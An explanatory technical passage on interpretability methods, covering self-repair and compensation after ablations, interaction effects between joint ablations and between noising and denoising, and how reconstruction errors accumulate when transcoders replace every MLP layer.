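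Individual neurons, the internal units of an MLP, can provide some of the compensation. In Pythia-160M, researchers ablated a head just before the final MLP and found, for each token, the neuron whose change restored the correct token's logit the most. That neuron had usually been lowering the logit in the normal run, and lowered it less after the ablation. A few neurons often accounted for much of the restoration. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 restored at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases tested.

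The neurons involved usually differed between prompts. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of tokens. Around 40% of the neurons in the last MLP also changed slightly, in both directions, and these changes largely cancelled. The contributions of the top few neurons can therefore add up to more than the whole layer's repair, which makes it hard to say what fraction of self-repair anti-erasure explains. Rushing and Nanda tried to devise a summary number but gave up because small changes to the set-up could alter it.

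### Taking over or letting go

The backup heads seem different, because they appear to take over a task that another head has stopped doing. Rushing and Nanda suggest that if each layer improves on a running guess at the next token, several heads may be able to do the same task. In this account, the first head does the task and leaves a signal in the stream that it is complete. If an ablation removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the task instead. In support, they note that the backup heads copy names on some other texts without any ablation, and that they also do so in the indirect-object task when they receive the stream that the Name Movers normally read. However, the researchers' informal impression was that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, have no replacements.

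In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much of what looks like later components taking over from an ablated one is closer to anti-erasure. They propose that the later components respond to that component in a fixed proportion, whether or not it is ablated. A single ablation cannot test this because it compares only two points, the normal run and the ablated run, and a component that responds in proportion can look identical at both to one that switches on when another fails. The researchers therefore varied the signal gradually.

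Their main task was to judge whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement had a partner that differed in one detail and was false. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts. Let a be a core neuron's activation on the statement in question and a′ its activation on the partner. With midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and contrast Δ = a′ − a, fixing the neuron at a value v amounts to a dose of

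λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

This dose describes where one activation lies and is unrelated to the total dose of steering. It is 1 at the neuron's normal value, −1 at the partner's value, and 0 at the midpoint, where the activation does not distinguish true from false. A dose above 1 or below −1 means the activation is outside the range between the two natural values.

Suppose a neuron has activation 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. On the true statement, the midpoint m is 2, the difference Δ is −2, and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of λ = 2 × (2 − 0)/(−2) = −2. The ablation therefore reverses the signal it was meant to remove, pushing it further towards "false" than the false statement does. Mean ablation at a value of 2 would give this pair a dose of 0, but the same mean gives −2 for a pair with activations of 2.6 and 2.2, because the two activations are so close. The largest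 dose that Ahmad and colleagues found under mean ablation was 5.1 in size. Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements gives a dose near 1 or −1, depending on the statement drawn, so it either changes little or reverses the signal. Some of the noise in self-repair may therefore come from ablations that differ in strength from prompt to prompt.

To measure a later unit's contribution, the researchers fixed the core at a chosen dose, replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, and recorded how far the margin for the right verdict fell. (A unit here is a neuron or a single direction within an attention head or MLP. When they computed the partner's value, they fixed the core at the same dose relative to the partner.) Within the natural range, they fitted

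E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the contribution at the midpoint and the slope γ shows how the contribution changes with the core's signal. They call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. Of 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative. That ratio says little about models in general, since the researchers had chosen units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood.

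In Gemma-2-9B, one neuron that acts as a counterweight to the core could be mistaken for a backup. In the normal run, it lowered the margin by 2.1 logits, summed over the true and false statements. When the core was set to its partner's value, the neuron raised the margin by 1.1 logits. It pushed against the core in both cases, but its effect on the margin changed sign because the edited core favoured the wrong verdict.

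The contributions changed smoothly with the dose. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the held-out doses halfway between, depending on the model. This is evidence against a component that responds only once the signal drops below some threshold. The response may not be exactly linear, though, because interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the held-out points better than the fitted lines did.

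Ahmad and colleagues applied the same method to the original backup heads in GPT-2 small. They varied the signal from two Name Movers and measured ten circuit heads in later layers. Seven of the ten followed the linear rule, all with negative slopes, and these included five of the seven backup heads. They conclude that the apparent backup was the release of a coupling already active in the normal run.

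These experiments are good evidence that compensation is gradual and starts before the signal is gone, but they do not show that every compensating component was working against the ablated one. A backup head would also have a negative slope if the Name Movers' output suppressed it and it did more of the copying as that output weakened, and "taking over" would be a fair description of that. Nor does a negative slope mean that a unit opposes the right answer in the normal run. One of the counterweights in Mistral-7B has an own value of 0.30 and a slope of −0.08, so the fitted line has it supporting the right verdict throughout the natural range, and more strongly as the core's signal fades. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that some components elsewhere may switch on only after an ablation.

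Their results also don't undermine the earlier finding about normalisation. In the three neurons they checked, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in contribution, far below the 30% in the earlier work. But they had replaced the core's activation with a value from the opposite kind of statement, or with an even more extreme value, and this doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream the way deleting a component usually does.

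### An edit that changed nothing

Compensation could also explain why an edit has no effect. Basu, Patel and colleagues used it to explain a failed attempt to correct medical errors in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026). They gave Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct 400 short patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard. The model's answers missed 79 of these hazards. But a probe at layer 23 could tell hazardous cases from harmless ones, ranking a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98% of the time.

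The researchers tried to make the model act on this information by editing the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sparse combination of learned features. They trained it at layer 14 of 28. Of its 16,384 features, 3,695 were significantly associated with hazards. The researchers clamped the 20 most strongly associated features to their average values on the hazards the model had caught, and then to twice those values. Neither edit corrected any of the 79 misses or disrupted any of the 65 correct detections. Clamping random features had no effect either.

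Basu and colleagues conclude that later layers compensated for the edit, but they did not measure the activations after layer 14. Compensation would mean that the edit caused a substantial drift, which later layers cancelled. The drift might instead have been small from the start, because the edit clamped only 20 features, while about 1,455 were active on a typical token. It might also have stayed within an activation plateau. Another possibility is that the features accompany hazards without influencing the model's answer, just as a probe can accurately detect information that the model doesn't use. Finally, the answers could have changed without affecting the score, since a keyword search decided whether each one had flagged a hazard.

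The result with random features also suggests that the edit may not have reached the model's computation at all. The method replaced the layer's state with the autoencoder's reconstruction. Reconstructions are normally imperfect, so the error alone should have changed at least a few of the 144 answers. Because none changed, the first thing to check is whether the edit was applied.

Edits at later layers did change answers. Adding a vector at layer 23, computed from the difference between caught and missed hazards, corrected 19 misses and disrupted 4 detections at the highest strength. This fits the idea that an edit is compensated for less when fewer layers follow it, but the method and size of the edit also differed. At low strength, a random vector changed about as many answers as the computed one. Some of those changes may have come from the generation settings, because the steered runs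 always took the most likely token and the baseline runs sampled at random. Basu and colleagues suggest steering several layers at once to overcome compensation. It would be worth first measuring the drift at layers 15 to 28 to see whether compensation occurs.

### What this means for ablating several layers

Researchers often choose what to ablate by removing one component at a time and ranking the components by how much damage each removal does. Self-repair can push an important component down this ranking. Rushing and Nanda think this seldom matters for the limited aim of deciding which components belong to a circuit, because a few components are so much more important than the rest that even a large fractional error leaves them near the top. They see more risk for borderline components, and on narrow tasks where the repair may be complete. To limit the artificial part of the repair, they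 suggest avoiding zero ablation or fixing the final normalisation's divisor at its value without the ablation.

The ranking is even less reliable for a series of ablations. McGrath and colleagues, who found the Hydra effect while developing a procedure that ablates components repeatedly, point out that scores based on total effects do not fully reflect how the intact network computes. A score measured with everything else intact includes compensation by later components, and the next ablation may remove one of those components. Ablating two layers together may therefore do a lot of damage even if ablating either one alone does little.

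The compensating components also affect one another. In GPT-2 small, the second Negative Name Mover, a head in layer 11, was one of the three heads that did not fit the linear rule. Its contribution fell and then rose as Ahmad and colleagues varied the Name Movers' signal. When they also controlled the other Negative Name Mover, in layer 10, the response became almost linear and its slope nearly quadrupled. The layer-10 head had been offsetting most of the change before it reached layer 11. An experiment that edits only the Name Movers would therefore greatly underestimate how strongly the layer-11 head can compensate.

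## Why joint edits do not give the sum of separate edits

How much damage an ablation does depends on which other components are still working. Write c(A) for the amount by which ablating component A lowers a score, such as the logit difference, and c(A,B) for the drop from ablating A and B together. The interaction effect is

c(A,B) − c(A) − c(B)

and it is zero if the two separate effects add up.

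Suppose A and B are redundant, so the score is 1 as long as at least one of them works. Ablating either one alone causes no drop in the score and ablating both causes a drop of 1, so the interaction is +1 and the effects are superadditive. Now suppose A and B work in series, with A finding a piece of information and B turning it into the answer. Ablating either one alone causes a drop of 1. Ablating both also causes a drop of 1, because ablating either one already loses the answer, so the interaction is −1 and the effects are subadditive.

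Both patterns occur in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gave it prompts of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", for which the valid endings are numbers above 32. Their score was the average logit of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones. Counting layers from 0, ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517, a total of 0.891. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which suggests that their functions partly overlap. The MLPs in layers 0 and 2 had an interaction of −0.391, as one would expect if the layer 2 MLP uses the layer 0 MLP's output.

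### Ablations can interact even in a linear model

In the ten-layer toy model, the separate drifts added up exactly, because the layers were linear. This additivity holds for edits that add a fixed vector, as steering usually does, but it fails for ablation. Suppose component A adds 1 to the stream, component B adds twice A's output, and the logit is the total, 3. Setting A to zero also makes B's output zero, so the logit falls by 3. Setting only B to zero lowers the logit by 2. Setting both to zero lowers it by 3, which is less than 5, the sum of the separate effects.

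If we instead use fixed edits, one subtracting 1 from A's output and the other subtracting 2 from B's, they separately lower the model's output by 3 and 2, as before. Together they lower it by 5, because B already writes 0 after the first edit and the second edit still subtracts 2. The size of an ablation, however, depends on what the component would otherwise write, so ablating B subtracts 2 in the intact model but 0 once A is ablated. The effects of ablations can therefore fail to add up both because the ablations change size and because later layers are nonlinear, while for fixed steering vectors the nonlinearity is the only cause.

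### Noising and denoising give different answers

Interactions also affect the scores that researchers give to single components. Let a be a clean prompt and a′ a corrupted one. Let M(a) be the activation of component M on a, and let Y(a, M(a′)) be the score when the model processes a with M set to its value on a′. Noising then gives the natural indirect effect,

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

and denoising gives the pure indirect effect,

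PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Both names come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that works out how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the difference between the two the interaction term:

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

INT can arise only if the change of prompt also reaches later layers by a route that bypasses M. Skip connections give every component such a route, because the residual stream that M reads also continues past M. For an attention head, the other heads in its layer provide more routes. Patching M changes M's output but not the signals that bypass it. In noising, later layers therefore receive M's corrupted output with clean bypass signals, while in denoising they receive M's clean output with corrupted bypass signals, so their response to M can differ between the two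 cases.

In the toy cases, suppose B is the bypass around A. If the two are redundant, noising A has no effect but denoising it restores the full 1, so INT is −1. If they work in series, noising A removes the full 1 but denoising it restores nothing, so INT is +1. These signs are the reverse of the interaction effects above because INT compares noising with denoising, while the interaction effect compares a joint ablation with separate ones.

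Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all three quantities for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts, and the corrupted prompt in each pair had new names, none of them repeated.

| Head | Role | Denoising (PIE) | Noising (NIE) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
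| Layer 5, head 5 | helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.082 | +1.062 |
| Layer 8, head 6 | turns attention away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.214 | +1.236 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

The Name Mover in the second row ranks 2nd of 144 by denoising but 142nd by noising, so noising alone makes it look harmful. The head in layer 5 ranks 2nd by noising but only 19th by denoising, because restoring it in a corrupted run has almost no effect while the heads it works with remain corrupted. A researcher who kept only the top heads from either ranking would discard part of the circuit.

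*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for whole circuits. The effect of restoring a circuit in a corrupted run differed from the effect of deleting it from a clean run by 0.224 to 0.852 in the five cases tested. The paper also reports non-negligible interactions between heads and MLPs in different layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### Curvature and the size of the edits

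Let Ψ(z) be the score as a function of z, the stream that M writes to. Let δ_M and δ_B be the changes in M's output and in the bypass between the two prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖

Here ∇²Ψ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how curved Ψ is. The four runs in the definition of INT give four values of z, the corners of a parallelogram. H̄ is the average Hessian over that parallelogram, and the maximum is over the same region.

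The proof uses the fact that NIE and PIE both measure the change in Ψ as M's output goes from its corrupted to its clean value, with a clean bypass for NIE and a corrupted bypass for PIE. Each is therefore an integral of Ψ's slope in the direction δ_M. The difference between the two slopes is an integral, along δ_B, of the mixed second derivative, which gives the formula. In the toy cases, the redundant score is A + B − AB and the series score is AB. Their mixed second derivatives are −1 and +1, and δ_M and δ_B both have size 1, so the formula gives the same values of INT as before.

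INT is zero if the change of prompt leaves either M or the bypass unchanged, or if Ψ is affine (linear plus a constant) over the parallelogram. This result concerns one component and its bypass. Two ablations in a linear model still need not be additive, as the example with values of 3 and 2 shows.

The bound is hard to compute because the largest curvature isn't known in advance, but it shows how interactions scale. If the curvature is roughly constant, halving both changes divides INT by four but only cuts the separate effects by about half. Small edits should therefore come closer to adding up than large ones. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the activations of six heads from the clean to the corrupted value, and the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. This pattern may not hold where there are activation plateaus, because a response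 that is flat up to a threshold and steep beyond it has very uneven curvature.

Some of the models researchers use to test circuit-finding methods have hardly any interaction. Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, keeps each program variable in its own subspace of the stream. In 99 of 129 Tracr models, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and input. A method that scores well on such models could still misrank the components of a trained model.

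### Choosing the prompts

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ranked every head by noising and by denoising on five tasks, and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders agree and near 0 if they are unrelated. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For the indirect-object task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when the prompt used new names with none repeated. The curvature formula explains this pattern, since similar prompts make both δ_M and δ_B small.

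The correlation was even lower in larger models, at 0.15 for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL. Larger models may have stronger interactions, but the number of heads could also explain the low correlations. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, most of which probably matter little for any one task, and tiny differences can change the ranking of heads whose effects are all close to zero. Comparing only the most important heads would be more informative.

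Using very similar prompts avoids most of the interaction, but it can hide part of the mechanism. With swapped names, none of the four induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, ranks in the top 26 under noising. One of them, a layer-5 head, ranks second when the corrupted prompt has no repeated name. Both swapped prompts contain a repeated name, so a head that detects repetition has much less to distinguish them by.

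### From pairs to larger sets

For a set C of components, the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more:

c(C) = Σ c(M) + Σ I(T), where T runs over all subsets of C with at least two members

For a pair, I is the interaction effect defined above. For three components, it is whatever remains of the joint effect after subtracting the separate effects and the three pair interactions:

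I(A,B,D) = c(A,B,D) − c(A,B) − c(A,D) − c(B,D) + c(A) + c(B) + c(D)

A set of n components has 2ⁿ − n − 1 such terms. The decomposition is an identity, so it holds for any model, but it cannot predict a joint effect by itself, because calculating the term for the whole set requires the result of ablating all n components together. The decomposition gives a prediction only if one assumes that the higher-order terms are negligible.

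The same decomposition applies to groups of components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues split the heads of GPT-2 small into the 26 in the indirect-object circuit and the other 118, and ablated heads by replacing their outputs with those from the corrupted prompts. Ablating the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other heads lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone, and the same was true on 860 of the 1,000 individual prompt pairs. The interaction between the two groups is −2.52.

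The other heads thus help the model when the circuit is intact and push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is gone. The logit difference can also fall below zero. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 in the intact model. If these prompts are similar, a drop of 3.68 leaves the two names with nearly equal logits, and a drop of 4.75 leaves the wrong name with the higher one. The size of the drop is therefore a poor guide to how much of a mechanism an ablation has removed.

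### Backup heads that matter only together

Redundant components should give superadditive effects, and the backup heads of the same circuit do. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that zero-ablating the three Name Movers reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Ablating them together with all eight documented backups reduced it by 1.30, nearly twice the sum of the eleven separate effects (0.67). The effects of ablating random sets of heads were about additive, so the excess doesn't come simply from removing many heads at once.

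The eight backups contribute very unequally, at least when the ablation uses values from corrupted prompts instead of zeros. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each backup's effect before and after ablating the Name Movers. For three of the four backups that most resemble Name Movers, the effect changed by less than 0.02. The effect of one head in layer 10 rose from 0.05 to 0.31. The effect of another in layer 11 rose from −0.36 to 0.24, so this head went from harmful to useful. These two heads account for about four-fifths of the total change across the eight.

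### Removing repeated layers

Subadditive effects are common when the edits cover neighbouring layers. In *Elastic-Depth Inference via Fixed-Prefix Layer Looping*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied Accordion, a 24-layer model that can run layers 7 to 18 twice in succession with the same weights. Its layers replace the ordinary MLP with a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. They removed what the attention and expert blocks of chosen layers added to the stream on the second pass. The first pass stayed intact, so no layer was missing altogether.

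The team measured how much the average negative log-probability per token rose on 1,800 documents, in thousandths of a nat (the unit used with natural logarithms). A rise of 10 means about 1% higher perplexity.

| Second passes removed | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Joint / sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 | 24.65 | 8.07 | 0.33 |
| 13, 14, 15 | 8.00 | 1.23 | 0.15 |
| 7, 11, 15 | 16.32 | 16.49 | 1.01 |
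| 10, 11 | 14.13 | 6.70 | 0.47 |
| 9, 10 | 14.91 | 14.45 | 0.97 |
| 9, 11 | 14.49 | 16.56 | 1.14 |
| all of 7 to 18 | 53.30 | 13.38 | 0.25 |

The ratio ranged from 0.15 to 0.33 for the four sets of three adjacent layers, and from 0.96 to 1.03 for the four spaced sets. The adjacent and spaced sets contain different layers, so the comparison does not isolate distance as the cause of this difference, as Zhang and colleagues caution. The pair results support their caution, because layers 9 and 10 are adjacent and almost additive. The ratios also do not show that later layers compensate, because they do not measure how those layers change after a removal.

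Training may explain part of the pattern. The model was trained with no repeats or with repeats of the first 3, 6, 9 or 12 layers of the window. Removing all twelve second passes therefore leaves a configuration used in training, while removing a single one usually does not. This would inflate the separate effects and make the joint effect look small in comparison. It would also explain why removing every other second pass, from layer 7 to layer 17, did much more harm (23.83) than removing all twelve. Training can't be the whole explanation, though, because removing the second passes of layers 7 to 9 also creates an untrained configuration, and the ratio there was still only 0.33.

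### Triple ablations in a single-cell model

The most one-sided result comes from Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer whose input tokens are the genes active in a cell. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) chose eight triplets of sparse-autoencoder features, each with one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11. He ablated the features singly, in pairs and all three together in 200 cells, and measured the effects on features in layer 17. Of 5,000 combinations of a triplet and an affected feature, 94.1% were subadditive, 5.8% were additive, and 7 were superadditive.

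On average, the joint effect was 0.74 of the sum of the separate effects for pairs and 0.59 for triplets from the same biological pathway. These figures don't require any three-way redundancy, though Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy deepens as more features are removed. Suppose three features each have an effect of 1, and each pair has a joint effect of 2 × 0.74 = 1.48, which means an interaction of −0.52 per pair. With no three-way interaction, the joint effect of all three would be 3 − 3 × 0.52 = 1.44, or 0.48 of the sum. The measured 0.59 is higher, so the three-way term would have to be slightly positive.

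The ratio is also biased towards subadditivity, because it divides the absolute size of the joint effect by the sum of the absolute sizes of the separate effects. If one ablation raises a feature by 1 and another lowers it by 1, and their effects add exactly, the joint effect and the ratio are both 0. The 94.1% therefore counts both redundant effects and effects that oppose each other. Using signed effects would separate the two.

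### Nuisance or finding

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against eliminating interactions, because the sign of an interaction gives information about how the components work together. Components in series should have a negative interaction effect, and this was true of all 36 pairs in which one head helps detect the repeated name and the other acts on that signal. A large interaction effect is also a useful warning that a component's score depends on the choice of prompts.

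However, the sign of an interaction effect isn't enough to identify the relationship between two heads. The heads that act on the repeated-name signal have positive interaction effects with the two Negative Name Movers because the Negative Name Movers do less harm when one of those heads is ablated, not because the heads are redundant. In the strongest case, ablating the layer-8 head in the table above cut the harm from 1.25 to 0.62. Interpreting these signs required knowing what the heads do, and few circuits are as well understood as this one.

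For someone who wants to predict the result of editing several layers, the interaction is mainly the error from adding up the effects of the separate edits. It is easy to measure for a chosen set of edits, since that takes one additional run on each prompt, but the difficulty is deciding which sets to test.

### The cost of searching for interactions

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets. Gong and colleagues took 2.9 seconds to ablate all 144 heads, one at a time, on 48 prompts with one GPU. At that rate, testing every subset of the 26-head circuit alone would take about 16 days. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and at the speed they measured for it, testing all pairs would take about a day and all triples about a year. Testing every pair is therefore practical even for a model of that size, but testing every possible set is not.

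One shortcut is to test components separately, then search for combinations only among the best ones. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) used this shortcut to find heads whose removal improves a model, and raised SmolLM3's arithmetic accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5%. The paper notes that the search may miss the best set. Redundant components are the clearest case where it can fail. If the score is A + B − AB and A is working (A = 1), ablating B changes nothing, and the derivative with respect to B is also zero. Gong and colleagues use a model of this kind to prove that single-component measurements on the intact network cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part.

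Their own method starts from a set of components the researcher already considers important. It measures the effect of every other component twice, once with that set intact and once with it ablated. The difference between the two effects equals the sum of the interaction terms of every order that link the component to the set, so the researcher doesn't have to calculate each term. For the three Name Movers and 141 other heads, this took 283 ablation runs over the prompts, compared with 567 for measuring the pair interactions separately.

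Ranking heads by how much their effect grew placed a documented backup above another head 94% of the time. Using pair interactions alone gave 93%, so the higher-order terms added little here. The best gradient-based score from the intact model reached only 67%, but two other measurements on the intact model did about as well as the new method. Ranking heads by how closely their output size tracked that of the Name Movers gave 93%, and ranking them by how strongly they attended to the correct name gave 96%, though the second works only if the researcher already knows what the backups do. The top eight heads by growth included only four of the eight documented backups, although that list may be incomplete. On twelve further tests covering four mechanisms, the scores agreed only weakly with a direct measure of how much each head repaired (average rank correlation 0.12). The method also depends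 on the starting set. When the researchers replaced the Name Movers with other sets of three heads that did similar damage, it ranked the backups no better than chance.

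## Replacing every layer with a sparse approximation

A replacement model substitutes sparse approximations for all the MLPs at once. Each approximation is slightly wrong, and the errors from early layers change the inputs to later approximations.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A single MLP neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders instead use a much larger set of learned features. An encoder multiplies the input by a matrix to get a score for each feature, and a selection rule, such as TopK, which keeps the k largest scores, sets most of them to zero. A decoder then multiplies each remaining score by its feature's direction and adds up the results.

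*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the same activation it reads, while a transcoder reconstructs an MLP's output from its input. Replacing the MLPs with transcoders lets researchers trace how a feature in one layer contributes to a feature in a later layer without going through thousands of neurons in between.

For a cross-layer transcoder, whose features also contribute to later layers, let a(j) hold the feature activations at layer j, and let W(j→l) be the decoder matrix from layer j to layer l. The reconstructed MLP output at layer l is

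ŷ(l) = Σ W(j→l) a(j), summed over all j ≤ l

Cross-layer transcoders can shorten the chains of features that a researcher has to follow. With per-layer transcoders, *Circuit Tracing* found a path of seven Copenhagen features on a prompt asking for the country that goes with Copenhagen. Cross-layer transcoders collapsed these into features at layer 1. But the original model may pass the signal along step by step, and an edit halfway along the chain would then have different effects in the original model and its replacement.

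Reconstruction is also much harder in some layers than in others. Zhuo and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, allowing 360 active features per token across the whole model. On average, the transcoders left about 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. When every layer had the same number of active features, the unexplained share was roughly 5% to 12% in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting training shift active features to the harder layers reduced the unexplained share in those layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

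### How the errors accumulate

Let M(z) be an MLP's output when the stream that reaches it is z, let T(z) be the transcoder's output, and let e(z) = M(z) − T(z) be the reconstruction error. In the original run the MLP receives u. Once earlier MLPs have been replaced, the transcoder receives u + D, where D is the drift so far. Its output differs from the original MLP's output by

T(u + D) − M(u) = [M(u + D) − M(u)] − e(u + D)

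The bracketed term is the change in the original MLP's output caused by the drift, and the last term is the transcoder's own error. Training usually keeps this error small for states like u, which are recorded from the original model, but u + D can fall outside the training distribution, where the error is larger.

Modest errors in each layer can change many predictions. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Anthropic trained on an 18-layer model had 10 million features and an average normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. When it replaced all the MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher if the test included easy predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* quotes the 50% figure without this condition.

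Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, measured the accumulated error in FLUX.1 schnell, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in four steps. The model runs the same transformer at each step, so errors can build up over steps as well as layers. Its first 19 blocks have separate MLPs for text and image. They replaced both MLPs in the first 16 of these blocks, 32 in total, without correcting any errors. They left the other three blocks unchanged, along with 38 later blocks that process text and image together.

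On 512 prompts, the model's final representation of the image had an average cosine similarity of 0.784 to the original, or an angle of about 38 degrees. The pictures kept their overall composition, object positions and style, but fine textures, small objects and sharp edges changed. The 0.784 would be easier to judge next to a baseline, such as the similarity between two pictures made from the same prompt with different starting noise. The individual transcoders left 4% to 30% of the variance unexplained for the image MLPs and about 1% or less for the text MLPs. When Mazur and colleagues tested the effects of particular features, they replaced only the MLPs that contained them, to keep the other transcoders' errors out of the experiment.

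### Three ways to test a replacement

A test of the whole replacement model cannot separate the transcoders' own errors from the errors they cause in one another. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore compared three tests on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters:

- The single-layer test replaces one MLP and leaves the others alone.
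- The clean-input test replaces every MLP, but each transcoder reads the stream from the original run, so it never sees another transcoder's errors.
- The error-propagating test replaces every MLP and lets each transcoder read whatever the earlier ones have produced, as happens when the replacement model runs on its own.

They also trained separate sets of transcoders under each of the three conditions. Most transcoders learn to reproduce MLP outputs, but these learned to match the original model's next-token distribution. The table gives the rise in the average negative log-probability per token, in nats, for transcoders that each replace a single layer.

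| Training condition | Test | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer | Single-layer | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Single-layer | Error-propagating | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| Clean-input | Clean-input | 0.18 at best |
| Clean-input | Error-propagating | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Error-propagating | Error-propagating | 0.32 at best |
| Error-propagating | Clean-input | 1.6 to 2.2 |

The original model's loss is 2.71, a perplexity of about 15. Increasing the loss by 0.32 raises the perplexity to about 21, and increasing it by 2.9 raises the perplexity above 270. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

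If every transcoder reproduced its MLP exactly, the three tests would give the same results. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude from the gaps between the results that a transcoder trained in the error-propagating condition learns to compensate for the specific errors of earlier transcoders. Together, such transcoders can imitate the model well even though each one describes the MLP it replaces poorly.

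Unfamiliar inputs can't explain the whole gap for the clean-input set. The single-layer set was also trained only on clean inputs, yet its loss rose by at most 0.99 in the error-propagating test, compared with at least 2.9 for the clean-input set. The extra loss probably comes from training the transcoders together, which can teach them errors that cancel one another on clean inputs but may not cancel when the inputs change.

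The single-layer scores can also be used to check whether the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. Each score is an average over four layers, so the four separate effects sum to between 0.52 and 0.76, while the joint effect is between 0.56 and 0.99. If the ends of these ranges belong to the same transcoders, the errors are superadditive, but the joint effect is only 1.1 to 1.3 times the sum. The factor could be much larger in a deep model, where errors can build up over more than four layers.

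Bushnaq and colleagues' own method was far less sensitive to the choice of test, with loss rising by about 0.32 to 0.42 in all three. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices and keeps those that matter for the current input. The remaining parts run through the model's original nonlinear functions, so the method removes some of the MLP's computation instead of imitating it with a different function. Training also removes many different combinations of parts, so the method learns to work with varied inputs. However, it is less accurate than the best transcoders under the condition those transcoders were trained for.

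The largest gaps in the table may not apply to ordinary transcoders. They are trained to match the MLP's output on clean inputs, so they don't learn to compensate for errors elsewhere. They probably behave more like the single-layer set, although they too receive inputs unlike those in training when a researcher installs them all at once.

### Reconstruction error and effect on the output

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a test on Gemma 3 4B in which whole-model and per-transcoder results diverge. The test compared each transcoder with a sparsified MLP, which is the original MLP with all but its most active neurons set to zero. Without further training, the sparsified MLP's squared error exceeded the variance of the original MLP's output, so always predicting the average output would have been more accurate.

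The researchers then trained a linear map to adjust the pruned MLP's output. With this map, the pruned MLP had a lower KL divergence from the original model than the transcoders did, but still a substantially higher reconstruction error. Adding more trainable parts lowered the reconstruction error but not the KL divergence. The result held in several other models, and the paper concludes that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour.

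The comparison is not entirely even, because the experimenters trained the linear map partly to reduce KL divergence, while transcoders normally learn only to reduce reconstruction error. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the training target rather than the neurons. Even so, the two measures clearly can disagree. A possible reason is that a shift's growth depends heavily on its direction, as the Jacobian measurements on Llama 3.1 8B showed. A large error in a direction that barely affects later layers can do less harm than a small error in a direction that affects them strongly.

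### Error nodes

To study how a model handles one prompt, researchers can remove the accumulated error. They run the original model, record each transcoder's reconstruction error e(u), and add that fixed vector back to the transcoder's output. The corrected model is called a local replacement model. In its attribution graph, a diagram of features and their connections, these vectors appear as error nodes.

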